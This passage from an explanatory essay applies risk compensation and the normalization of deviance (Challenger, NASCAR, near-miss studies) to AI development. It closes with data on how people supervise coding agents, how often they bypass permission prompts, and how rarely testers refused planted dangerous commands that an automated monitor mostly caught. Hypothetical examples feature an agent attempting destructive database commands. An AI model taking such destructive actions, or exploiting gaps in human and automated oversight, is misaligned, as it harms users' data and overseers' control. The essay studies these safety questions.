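When *k* is 1, doubling the safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. Survival would have risen to 0.78 if the laboratory had stayed at *C* = 1, but it raises *C* to 3 because the expected value there is 1.89, compared with 1.56 at *C* = 1. When *k* is 0, the laboratory considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe, and the increase in *C* exactly offsets the safety work. Safety work raises survival only when *k* is negative, meaning the laboratory considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. Trammell presumes that a positive *k* is more typical.

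In this model, the laboratory's chance of survival depends only on the ratio of *C* to *S*, so when *S* doubles, the laboratory can have twice the capability at the same risk. At that level of risk, adding the same amount of capability reduces the chance of survival half as much as before. Trammell compares this to a government that improves carrot farming. Carrots become cheaper, so people will probably eat more of them, but they won't necessarily spend the savings on more potatoes. Carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival, so safety work will probably lead to more capability but may not make survival more likely.

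The laboratory keeps adding capability until a further unit would reduce its chance of survival by the same proportion as it would raise the payoff. This happens when *C* + *k* equals *S*, so doubling *S* means doubling *C* + *k*. If *k* = 1 and *S* rises from 2 to 4, *C* triples from 1 to 3. What the laboratory already has to lose stays the same while the prize grows, so the prospect of losing it restrains the laboratory less.

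### What the result depends on

One strong assumption is that more capability always brings more benefit. If capability beyond *C* = 3 is instead useless to the laboratory, and *k* stays at 1, survival still falls from 0.61 to 0.47 as safety work (*S*) rises from 2 to 4. After that, the laboratory gains nothing from more capability, so further safety work lowers the risk, and survival rises to 0.69 at *S* = 8 and 0.83 at *S* = 16.

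Aviation seems to have followed this U-shaped path. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight, because passengers gain little when pilots fly recklessly.

The effect also depends on the kind of safety work. In the model, an improvement helps most where the laboratory takes the most risk. Automatic backups of a test database would instead make existing work safer without making it more tempting to use the live database. Trammell recommends looking for measures like this, which protect uses that would have gone ahead anyway.

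The result is also weaker in the short term. In the model, the laboratory responds fully to the safety work, but in practice a response takes time, and the risk is lower until then.

In a reply to Trammell's post, one reader objected that developers can compensate for safety improvements only if they are now holding back. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work just reduces risk. The reader doubted that developers were showing much restraint and thought they might never do so. Trammell largely agreed about the present, since AI systems in 2024 were not dangerous enough for fear of accidents to limit developers much, but expected this to change. If later systems offered enormous benefits and posed large risks, developers would have more reason to hold back, and each safety improvement would then lead them to give up more of that restraint.

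The exchange took place two years before prominent developers publicly discussed slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, recount how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities, and how other AI leaders voiced support. Endorsing restraint is easier than practicing it, but if developers do begin to hold back because of danger, the reader's objection becomes weaker.

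### When a system only seems safer

So far the laboratory has known the true risk. Now suppose it concludes from a run of quiet months that *S* is 4 when *S* is still 2. With *k* = 1 it chooses *C* = 3, as it would with the real improvement, but survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22. A real improvement would have offset part of the extra risk, but here nothing offsets it.

A laboratory that always overrates its safety by the same factor is in more danger at every level of safety, but improving safety still lowers its chance of survival. If it believes *S* is twice its true value, raising the true *S* from 2 to 4 lowers survival from 0.22 to 0.17. How much the laboratory compensates depends on how far it misjudges the *improvement*. Suppose it judged *S* correctly at 2, and *S* then rises to 4. If it believes the new value is 3, it chooses *C* = 2 and survival stays at 0.61. If it doesn't notice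 the change, survival rises to 0.78. If it believes the new value is 8, survival falls to 0.17.

Trammell concludes that safety work does more good when people underrate it, but a laboratory can hardly avoid knowing about the safeguards it installs. It is more practical to show decision-makers how dangerous the system still is, for example by testing it for dangerous abilities. The reader who raised the objection about restraint similarly argued that much technical safety research helps developers agree on how large the risk is, which makes the most optimistic developer less likely to press ahead alone.

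### Competing developers

Competition gives developers another reason to trade extra safety for capability. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, companies that accept more risk can build more powerful systems, which help them outcompete their rivals. A safety breakthrough lets every company build the same system at lower risk, but competition pushes each one to build a more powerful system instead of keeping the extra safety, so the breakthrough may leave the world no safer.

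This happens only while companies can still afford to increase performance. Some may already be at a "performance boundary", where more performance would be too expensive, and there safety research always lowers the risk. In the model, small safety improvements therefore help most when companies care little about safety. Companies that care more have stayed below the boundary, and a small improvement may lead them to move closer to it.

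Trager and his co-authors also found cases in which a safety improvement raised total risk. This happened only when the improvement worked equally well at every level of performance and the model used a particular formula for deciding who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers such cases highly unlikely in practice. Trammell takes them more seriously because his model produces them whenever *k* is positive and a developer is far from its limit. He too expects the offset to be partial in most real settings.

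Competition can also reduce safety margins, even when no system has become safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) in which precautions slow a company down. Each company cuts precautions to improve its chance of finishing first, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. This differs from risk compensation, but outside observers may find it hard to tell the two apart.

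One difference is that a company in a race should respond to whether it is ahead or behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who had fallen behind in a game were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponent's last move. Attitude to risk alone did not explain these choices. The players were not running AI companies, but the result supports using the timing of rivals' launches to tell the two causes apart.

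Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result about safety research. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady pace. There is no risk as long as neither firm is above the threshold. If either firm exceeds it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

Suppose that the two firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced and by 5 percent if both kept pace with safety. If the chance of disaster above the threshold is constant, both earn more by keeping pace once that chance exceeds 5 percent a year, which is the growth they give up. If faster safety research let them grow by 8 percent a year without risk, they would earn more by keeping pace once the chance of disaster exceeded 2 percent. They would then have less reason to race, because they would give up less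 growth by staying safe. They might still race, since over a middle range of risk both racing and keeping pace are stable outcomes, and each firm may expect the other to race.

By the same arithmetic, a safeguard can increase the risk firms run. In the first case, where growth is 5 percent at the safe pace, both firms have good reason to stay below the threshold if the chance of disaster above it is 6 percent a year. If a safeguard cuts that chance to 4 percent, both earn more by racing, and the risk they run rises from zero to 4 percent a year. Safety research that lets firms advance further without danger favors restraint, but research that makes crossing the threshold less deadly can encourage racing.

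*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how subsidizing computing power for AI developers affects safety. The effect depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing. Subsidizing a much more safety-conscious developer often helps, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful can do harm.

### Evidence from roads and race tracks

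These models show that compensation can be large, but its actual size has to be measured, and most of the measurements come from cars. In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to install seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. The economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, and compared that with the actual number of deaths. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) he concluded that the offset to the expected savings in lives was "virtually complete". Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents, as one would expect if protected drivers drove less carefully.

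Peltzman's estimate could easily be wrong, because it relied on a guess about what would have happened without regulation. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) objected that Peltzman had used unsuitable combined death rates and poor proxies. When he corrected these, the same model indicated that regulation had saved lives.

Robertson later used better data in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), which compared vehicles built under the federal rules with others, allowing for type and age, among 236,000 vehicles involved in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. He estimated that the rules had prevented some 37,000 deaths in those four years. Regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's explanation requires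 more. Drivers may still have become slightly more careless, because the rules also required safer brakes, which could have hidden the effect on pedestrians, but this cannot have come close to cancelling the benefit of the rules.

Later estimates mostly fall between these two. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some riskier driving, but the safety devices' direct benefit far outweighed it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. The Angry Bear blog post *Peltzman Effect* lists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's study of seat-belt laws among those that found a much weaker effect or none. Peltzman now calls his paper "a primitive piece of work". In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says the remaining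 debate is about how large the response is in each case.

Drivers may take considerably more risk when their cars have anti-lock brakes. In a field study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as similar cabs without them. Econlib mentions later studies in which drivers with such brakes followed the car in front more closely. One plausible reason drivers would respond more to better brakes than to a padded instrument panel is that they feel the brakes every time they use them, whereas the panel makes no difference to an ordinary trip.

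The effect of safer cars on how people drive is hard to isolate on public roads, because weather, alcohol and traffic change too. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, avoided much of this problem by studying NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where similar cars race on the same tracks and the organizers require safety equipment. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), which summarizes their results from 1972 to 1993, reckless driving rose by about 2 percent when cars became 10 percent safer. If that means 10 percent fewer injuries per accident and 2 percent more accidents, injuries still fall by about 8 percent. Accidents would have to rise by about 11 percent to cancel the safety gain.

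Research on later seasons found a somewhat stronger response. According to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), Andrew Maness examined 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and found that recklessness rose by up to 3.8 percent for each 10 percent gain in safety. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied what happened when NASCAR made a head-and-neck restraint compulsory. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased, and drivers passed some of the risk to spectators and pit crews, who had no say in the matter.

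Formula One is the clearest case of a full offset. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing resembles the models of competing developers more than commuting does, because a racing driver may win by taking a little more risk. But compensation in NASCAR was well short of complete, so competition alone doesn't guarantee that a safety gain disappears.

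### Do people aim for a fixed level of risk?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman's. As *Alignment Backfire* (2026) summarizes his theory of risk homeostasis, first proposed in 1982, a population has a target level of risk and adjusts its behavior until it returns to that level. If he was right, a full offset would be the normal result of any safety device, and only a change in the target itself would make people safer. (An organization can also adopt a rule that steers towards a chosen incident rate, but Wilde meant something people do without one.)

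Traffic records are hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory. Science Serving Society reports that deaths per distance traveled fell by between 4 and 10 percent a year in 12 industrialized countries from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. A defender of the theory could reply that people aim for a certain risk per hour, not per mile, and drive faster on safer roads. But a fall of 4 percent a year over twenty years cuts deaths per mile by more than half, so average speeds would have had to more than double to keep the risk per hour the same. At 10 percent a year, they would have had to rise eightfold.

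The theory is easier to defend if the target is a yearly risk per person, because people also drove more miles. But if its defenders inferred the target from the number of deaths, almost no evidence could count against the theory, because they could treat any fall in deaths as a change in the target. The NASCAR results and the estimates by Crandall and Graham support the weaker idea that people offset some of the safety they gain by taking more risks, although Robertson's data show no sign of this.

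### How large an offset to expect

Riskier use should offset little of a safety improvement when people already get most of what they want from a system. For example, a software company whose programmers already let the agent do every job it is good at will probably keep most of the benefit of a new filter. The offset should be larger when users notice the improvement and gain a lot from taking more risk, as with racing drivers and perhaps the Munich taxis. A full offset requires either a coincidence or something like Trammell's case with *k* = 0, and there is little good evidence of full offsets outside Formula One.

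A safeguard can most easily lead to more incidents when fear had kept people from using the system at all. Suppose a hospital has refused to let AI agents change patient records. It has no incidents of that kind, so a safeguard that persuades it to allow such changes can only increase the number. The decision may still be right if the agents save nurses many hours or catch errors that people miss. In an Econlib post, the economist David Henderson makes the same point about Peltzman's drivers, who benefited from arriving sooner, a benefit that a count of deaths leaves out. Patients might weigh the hospital's decision differently, since they suffer the effects of errors while the hospital saves on wages.

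Compensation also takes time, which makes early results misleading. A company that installs a filter in January may see its fewest incidents in February, before anyone has thought of new work for the agent. If managers treat February's rate as the filter's lasting effect and widen access because of it, the wider access will use up the safety margin they were relying on.

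## How organizations come to accept what they once treated as a warning

The managers in the last example knew they were trading safety for useful work when they gave their agent access to the live database. An organization can also lose a safety margin without anyone choosing to. It sees a warning, carries on for what seems a good reason, and nothing goes wrong, so the next warning of the same kind looks less alarming. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to see a breach of a safety norm as normal because no disaster followed. She developed the idea from the records of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven.

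### Four years of damaged seals

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one a backup for the other, sealed each joint between segments. Nobody expected hot gas to reach either ring, but it did, and the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes what happened next.

The first anomaly came in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, when gas burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring. NASA engineers had already objected to the joint, calling the manufacturer's defense of it "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo. But the shuttle landed safely, and flights continued. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, blamed holes in the putty that shielded the rings and began testing other ways to apply it.

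NASA and Thiokol then widened their definition of acceptable damage. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol relied on a calculation that gas could burn at most 0.090 inch into a ring, and on a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed. NASA accepted the 0.005-inch difference as a safety margin, although the original design had allowed for no damage.

In January 1985, after a launch at 53°F, engineers found that gas had blown past a primary O-ring in a space shuttle booster and heated the backup ring. Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the same thing might happen on the next flight, but called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". On a flight that April, a primary ring eroded by 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which was meant to stop flights until someone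 had resolved the problem or explained why it would not recur, but he then waived it for every later flight.

Mulloy's reason was technical: he believed that a weak leak test had missed a ring that never sealed, and NASA had since raised the test pressure. But the test pressure could itself blow holes in the putty. As NASA raised it in two steps, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent.

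On the evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Managers would normally have asked for proof that it was safe to fly, but this time they asked the engineers to prove that it was unsafe, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares *Challenger* with the later loss of the shuttle *Columbia*. The engineers had no figures linking cold to erosion, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch never heard of the objection.

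NASA had the data to support the engineers. In the commission's flight-by-flight record, the joints between booster segments showed damage or heating on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer launches whose boosters NASA recovered. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F when it launched. The evening before, the participants had compared only flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. Without the undamaged flights, they could not see how the rate of damage changed with temperature.

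The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, compared such launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagreed, writing in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. The documents largely support her, but some people did see the danger. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July 1985 that a flight might fail if the company did not find a solution in time. Managers also signed each waiver, and although nobody intended a seal to burn through, people repeatedly chose to accept slightly more damage than before.

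Their successes were weak evidence of safety in any case. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a risk as high as about 12 percent per flight.

### Drift toward the edge

At NASA, people misread survival as evidence of safety. Work can also become more dangerous without any such mistake, according to the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) pictures daily work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The company fails financially if work crosses the first, the workload becomes unbearable if it crosses the second, and people lose control of the work and accidents happen if it crosses the third.

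People constantly vary how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen compares these small changes to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers favor the changes that save money and workers favor those that save effort, and both preferences push work toward the safety boundary. A safety campaign counters this only as long as somebody keeps it up.

People notice cost and effort every day, but they may notice the safety boundary only when they cross it. Backup safeguards make the boundary even harder to notice. Suppose an accident requires four independent safeguards to fail on the same job, and each fails one time in ten. The risk is 1 in 10,000 per job, and a team has a 99 percent chance of completing 100 jobs without an accident. If people stop using one safeguard, the risk per job rises tenfold, but the chance of completing 100 jobs without an accident is still 90 percent. If they drop a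 second, that chance falls to 37 percent. The first shortcut will probably seem harmless, and a different department may take the second without knowing about the first.

Rasmussen finds this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge, Belgium, which killed 193 people. Different parts of the shipping business had made separate decisions about passenger numbers, truck loads, timetables and docking. Each decision saved time or money for the part of the business that made it, and nobody saw how the decisions combined.

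In this model, people cut corners for other reasons, and a lack of incidents only means that nothing stops them. A drifting company would loosen supervision even if nobody read the incident log, so a quiet period followed by lighter supervision does not show that the good record caused the change. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which supports the logic of the model but does not show how often real organizations drift.

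### Near misses that look like successes

Experiments can test more directly whether a lucky escape makes people bolder. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, count an escape as a near miss only if it depended on chance, not if a safeguard worked as intended. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

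In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive on. They learned that a severe storm was 95 percent likely and would have a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels, so the risk of losing the rover that day was 38 percent. Dillon and Tinsley told only one group that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen (2011), reports that about 75 percent of that group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the other group.

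A rover with a 40 percent risk in each storm would survive three storms in a row about 22 percent of the time. A participant might reasonably have taken the escapes as a sign that the 40 percent figure was too high, but a few escapes hardly justify such a large difference.

A near miss can even be bad news overall. Suppose the software company expects its agent to attempt a destructive command once in 10,000 sessions and expects half of these attempts to succeed, so the expected rate of damage is 1 in 20,000 sessions. In the next 1,000 sessions, the agent makes five attempts, and all five fail by luck. Attempts now appear to happen once in 200 sessions. If the managers had at first considered every success rate from zero to 100 percent equally likely, the five failures would lower their estimate of the success rate from one half to one seventh. The expected rate of damage would then be 1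 in 1,400 sessions, about 14 times as high as they had thought, even though they may be relieved that the attempts failed.

How people describe a near miss also matters. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about a cruise, a household facing a hurricane, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to the study's summary, quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), people made riskier decisions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An incident log that records "no data lost" may therefore encourage different decisions from one that records "data survived only because the network went down".

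The effect may be weaker outside experiments. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) argues that near misses can lead people to protect themselves less. But Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of evacuations in 1996 by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter. Hurricane Bertha had missed South Carolina, and when Hurricane Fran threatened later that year, Dow and Cutter found no evidence that the earlier false alarm had made people less willing to leave. Residents who stay behind risk their lives, unlike participants in the rover experiment, who risked only an imaginary vehicle.

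### The diagnosis for AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September 2026 by Emilio Barkett and three co-authors, applies this research to AI laboratories. It uses *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 to illustrate four mechanisms:

- production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle and leaves those who urge caution to prove their case;
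- false assurance from prior success, in which people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety;
- structural secrecy, in which the division of labor and layers of management keep warnings from people who could act on them, even if nobody hides anything;
- erosion of independent oversight, in which regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

The claim about oversight has the best documentary support. AI companies publish the policies meant to limit their own deployments, and they define, carry out and enforce the checks themselves. Boeing employees similarly did much of the certification work that the Federal Aviation Administration nominally supervised. But "erosion" may be the wrong word for AI. Barkett and his co-authors themselves call its governance embryonic, so there was little independent oversight to erode.

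The evidence cited for structural secrecy is public statements by safety researchers who left AI companies, including William Saunders's testimony to the US Senate. Several of these accounts describe standards slipping as deployments passed without visible trouble. This is the most direct evidence for the feedback loop, although people who resign in protest are not a typical sample of employees. The further claim that test results may lack the authority to change a decision is weaker, because the two papers cited for it cover how to find flaws in models, not what managers do with the findings.

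Official documents from China and the United States show that governments treat AI as a strategic contest. However, the claim that the burden of proof inside AI laboratories has shifted as it did at NASA depends mostly on analogy, because its support consists largely of theoretical work on AI races and general arguments about incentives.

The evidence for false assurance is the weakest, though false assurance matters most to how incident rates affect deployment. Researchers have documented models that pass tests and still behave badly. The paper also cites OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which shows that dangerous behavior can escape a test environment. Neither shows that a series of releases without incidents led a laboratory to lower its standards. For that claim, the paper cites a 2021 survey of large AI models, which predates ChatGPT and so cannot document how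 companies responded to later releases.

Barkett and his co-authors concede much of this. They say they have no conclusive proof, and that the evidence also fits organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They add that engineers can measure a burned O-ring more easily than a flaw in a model, and that AI developers discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

One proposed test is to track how safety policies change over time. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but competitive events if deviance is becoming normal. This test could reveal production pressure, but it would miss loosening caused by a good safety record, which would follow periods with few incidents.

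### What disasters cannot show

Barkett and his co-authors chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators had done so because the cases ended in disaster. They acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. Such a sample could also make drift look dangerous even if it had no effect. Suppose 900 of 1,000 organizations are drifting and 9 of them suffer disasters, while 1 of the 100 that are not drifting does. Investigators would find drift in nine of the ten disasters, even though the risk is 1 percent in both groups.

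They also cite a review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, which found signs of normalization in every industry. If drift is that common and major disasters are rare, most drifting organizations go a long time without one, and some may correct themselves.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA halted launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts in a strut because these problems had an obvious connection to losing a shuttle. NASA accepted damage more readily when it was familiar and hard to interpret. A general loss of concern for safety would not explain that difference.

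Research on high-reliability organizations offers a stronger counterexample. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes US aircraft carriers, where planes land on a crowded deck day and night. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flight operations if they see danger, and faces no penalty for a false alarm. Those who want to continue therefore have to show that it is safe, despite intense pressure to keep planes moving.

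However, these researchers chose organizations with good records, so their work has the opposite selection problem. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found a history of close calls in the US nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Carrier crews also practice the same operations thousands of times, while an AI laboratory may replace its model within months. The crews show that an organization can resist drift, but it is less clear that a laboratory could do so in the same way.

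### How caution fades after a disaster

After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the joint and reformed its safety organization. It then flew 87 missions over 17 years without a major accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that budget pressure during that time led NASA to cut safety staff and hand more work to contractors, which undid many of the reforms.

One NASA reform made it easier to ignore a new danger. The agency had begun to label familiar problems "in-family" so that unusual ones would receive more attention, but strikes by insulating foam during launch came to count as familiar. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers postponed the deadline for a fix until after *Columbia*'s next flight. On that flight, foam hit the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return in February 2003, killing seven astronauts.

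NASA's caution faded under budget cuts and tight schedules, so it is unclear from its history whether memory would have faded without that pressure. Households that buy flood insurance do not face it. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared insurance records with large regional floods across the United States. The number of policies rose by about 9 percent after a flood, then fell steadily back to its earlier level within about a decade. It also rose about a third as much in places that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area, which suggests that buyers respond to vivid news as well as to direct experience.

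Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program*, found that the median new flood insurance policy lasted only two to four years, and not much longer in areas with a high risk of flooding. Some policyholders presumably moved or could no longer afford the premium. Owners tended to keep their insurance longer after small claims but drop it sooner after large ones.

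## How people who supervise AI agents relax with experience

People who supervise a machine can become worse at noticing its failures within half an hour. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability either stayed high, stayed low, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people caught substantially fewer failures when the reliability was constant than when it kept changing.

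This complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people then caught failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. The complacency seems to depend on having other work to do, as programmers usually do while an agent runs in another window. A good record can't be the whole explanation, because people also became complacent with automation that was consistently poor.

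### Why people miss rare failures

People also miss things simply because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They almost never reported a tool that wasn't there. Later experiments suggested that many such misses are hasty answers, which people catch if they can correct their last response. A programmer who approves a deletion too quickly may not be able to reverse it.

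Some real dangers are rarer than Wolfe's tools, which appeared one time in a hundred. In an airport-security game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in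 ordinary work but only 12 percent in the later session. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that airport screeners show the same effect and that drivers notice fewer hazards when hazards become rare, which matters for anyone supervising a self-steering Tesla. The effect has proved hard to eliminate, although planting extra targets can reduce it.

Dangerous actions by a coding agent may be rarer still. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor checked more than 1 billion decisions by Anthropic's in-house agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. At that rate, a programmer who reviewed 100 such decisions each workday would see one that the monitor would block about once every two years. Dangerous actions should be more common among those that trigger a permission prompt, because many harmless actions don't trigger one,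 but they are probably still rare.

Ignoring most prompts can be reasonable. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a programmer will spend about 28 hours reading prompts to catch one dangerous command. That is well worth the time if the command would have wiped the customer database, but not if it would have deleted a file that has a backup.

### What experienced users do differently

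Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy also shows how supervision of Claude Code changed with experience while manual approval was still the default. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users switched off approval entirely in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for some 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

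Either complacency or better supervision could explain this. In the text reprinted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as "some form of active monitoring". On this view, experienced users have stopped approving every step because they prefer to watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That could well be the better method, because people are bad at spotting rare dangers in a long series of steps.

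The move away from approvals might explain the rise in interruptions, because people who approve every action have little need to interrupt. But it could explain the whole rise only if there were a very large gap between the two kinds of session. If every session had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21 percent of turns in sessions without approvals and 1 percent in the others. If the gap was smaller, experienced users must also have changed how they behave in sessions of the same kind. Either way, many of them are watching at least some of what the agent does.

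It is less clear that users are watching for danger. Of the reasons The Decoder lists for interrupting an agent, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but a user who interrupts a slow agent is not necessarily watching for danger. Even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without interruption.

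The number of interventions is a poor measure of attention because it also depends on how good the agent is. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so intervening less may have been the right response.

Experience may also explain less of the change than it seems to. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to switch off approvals from the start. Anthropic's February study also did not measure what share of harmful actions people stopped before and after they gained experience, so it cannot show that supervision improved.

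### An experiment with a dangerous prompt

Six months later, Anthropic published more direct data on the approval step. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that March. Users may have become less careful, but a better agent would also give them less to refuse. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure.

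Users were much stricter about plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code proposed. A bad plan spoils the work they asked for, and bad plans are apparently common enough to be worth checking for.

Many people had turned off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and some of these rules allowed any command. At some point, 62 percent had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

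The 1,053 paid testers did see them, and still refused only 13.6 percent of the planted dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89 percent. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. (Approving a planted command did not run it.)

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 percent of the 116 that it missed. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that adding an ordinary click-through approval to the check would stop very few additional commands.

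Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, rejecting about 17 percent of those that appeared early and about 5 percent of those that came after at least 50 other prompts. The feedback loop could be operating within a single session, with each harmless prompt making testers less inclined to read the next. Tiredness would produce the same decline, and so would a difference between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Vendors could separate the first two explanations by showing a second dangerous command soon after a tester catches the first. Testers who had been lulled by harmless prompts should then be more alert, while tired testers should not.

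Rarity alone is unlikely to explain such a low refusal rate, since Wolfe's participants still found 70 percent of the tools when only one picture in a hundred contained one. But those participants knew they were looking for tools, whereas nobody had told the testers to look for danger. The testers also faced less serious consequences from a mistake than a programmer on a live system, who would probably refuse more often.

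### From an option to the default

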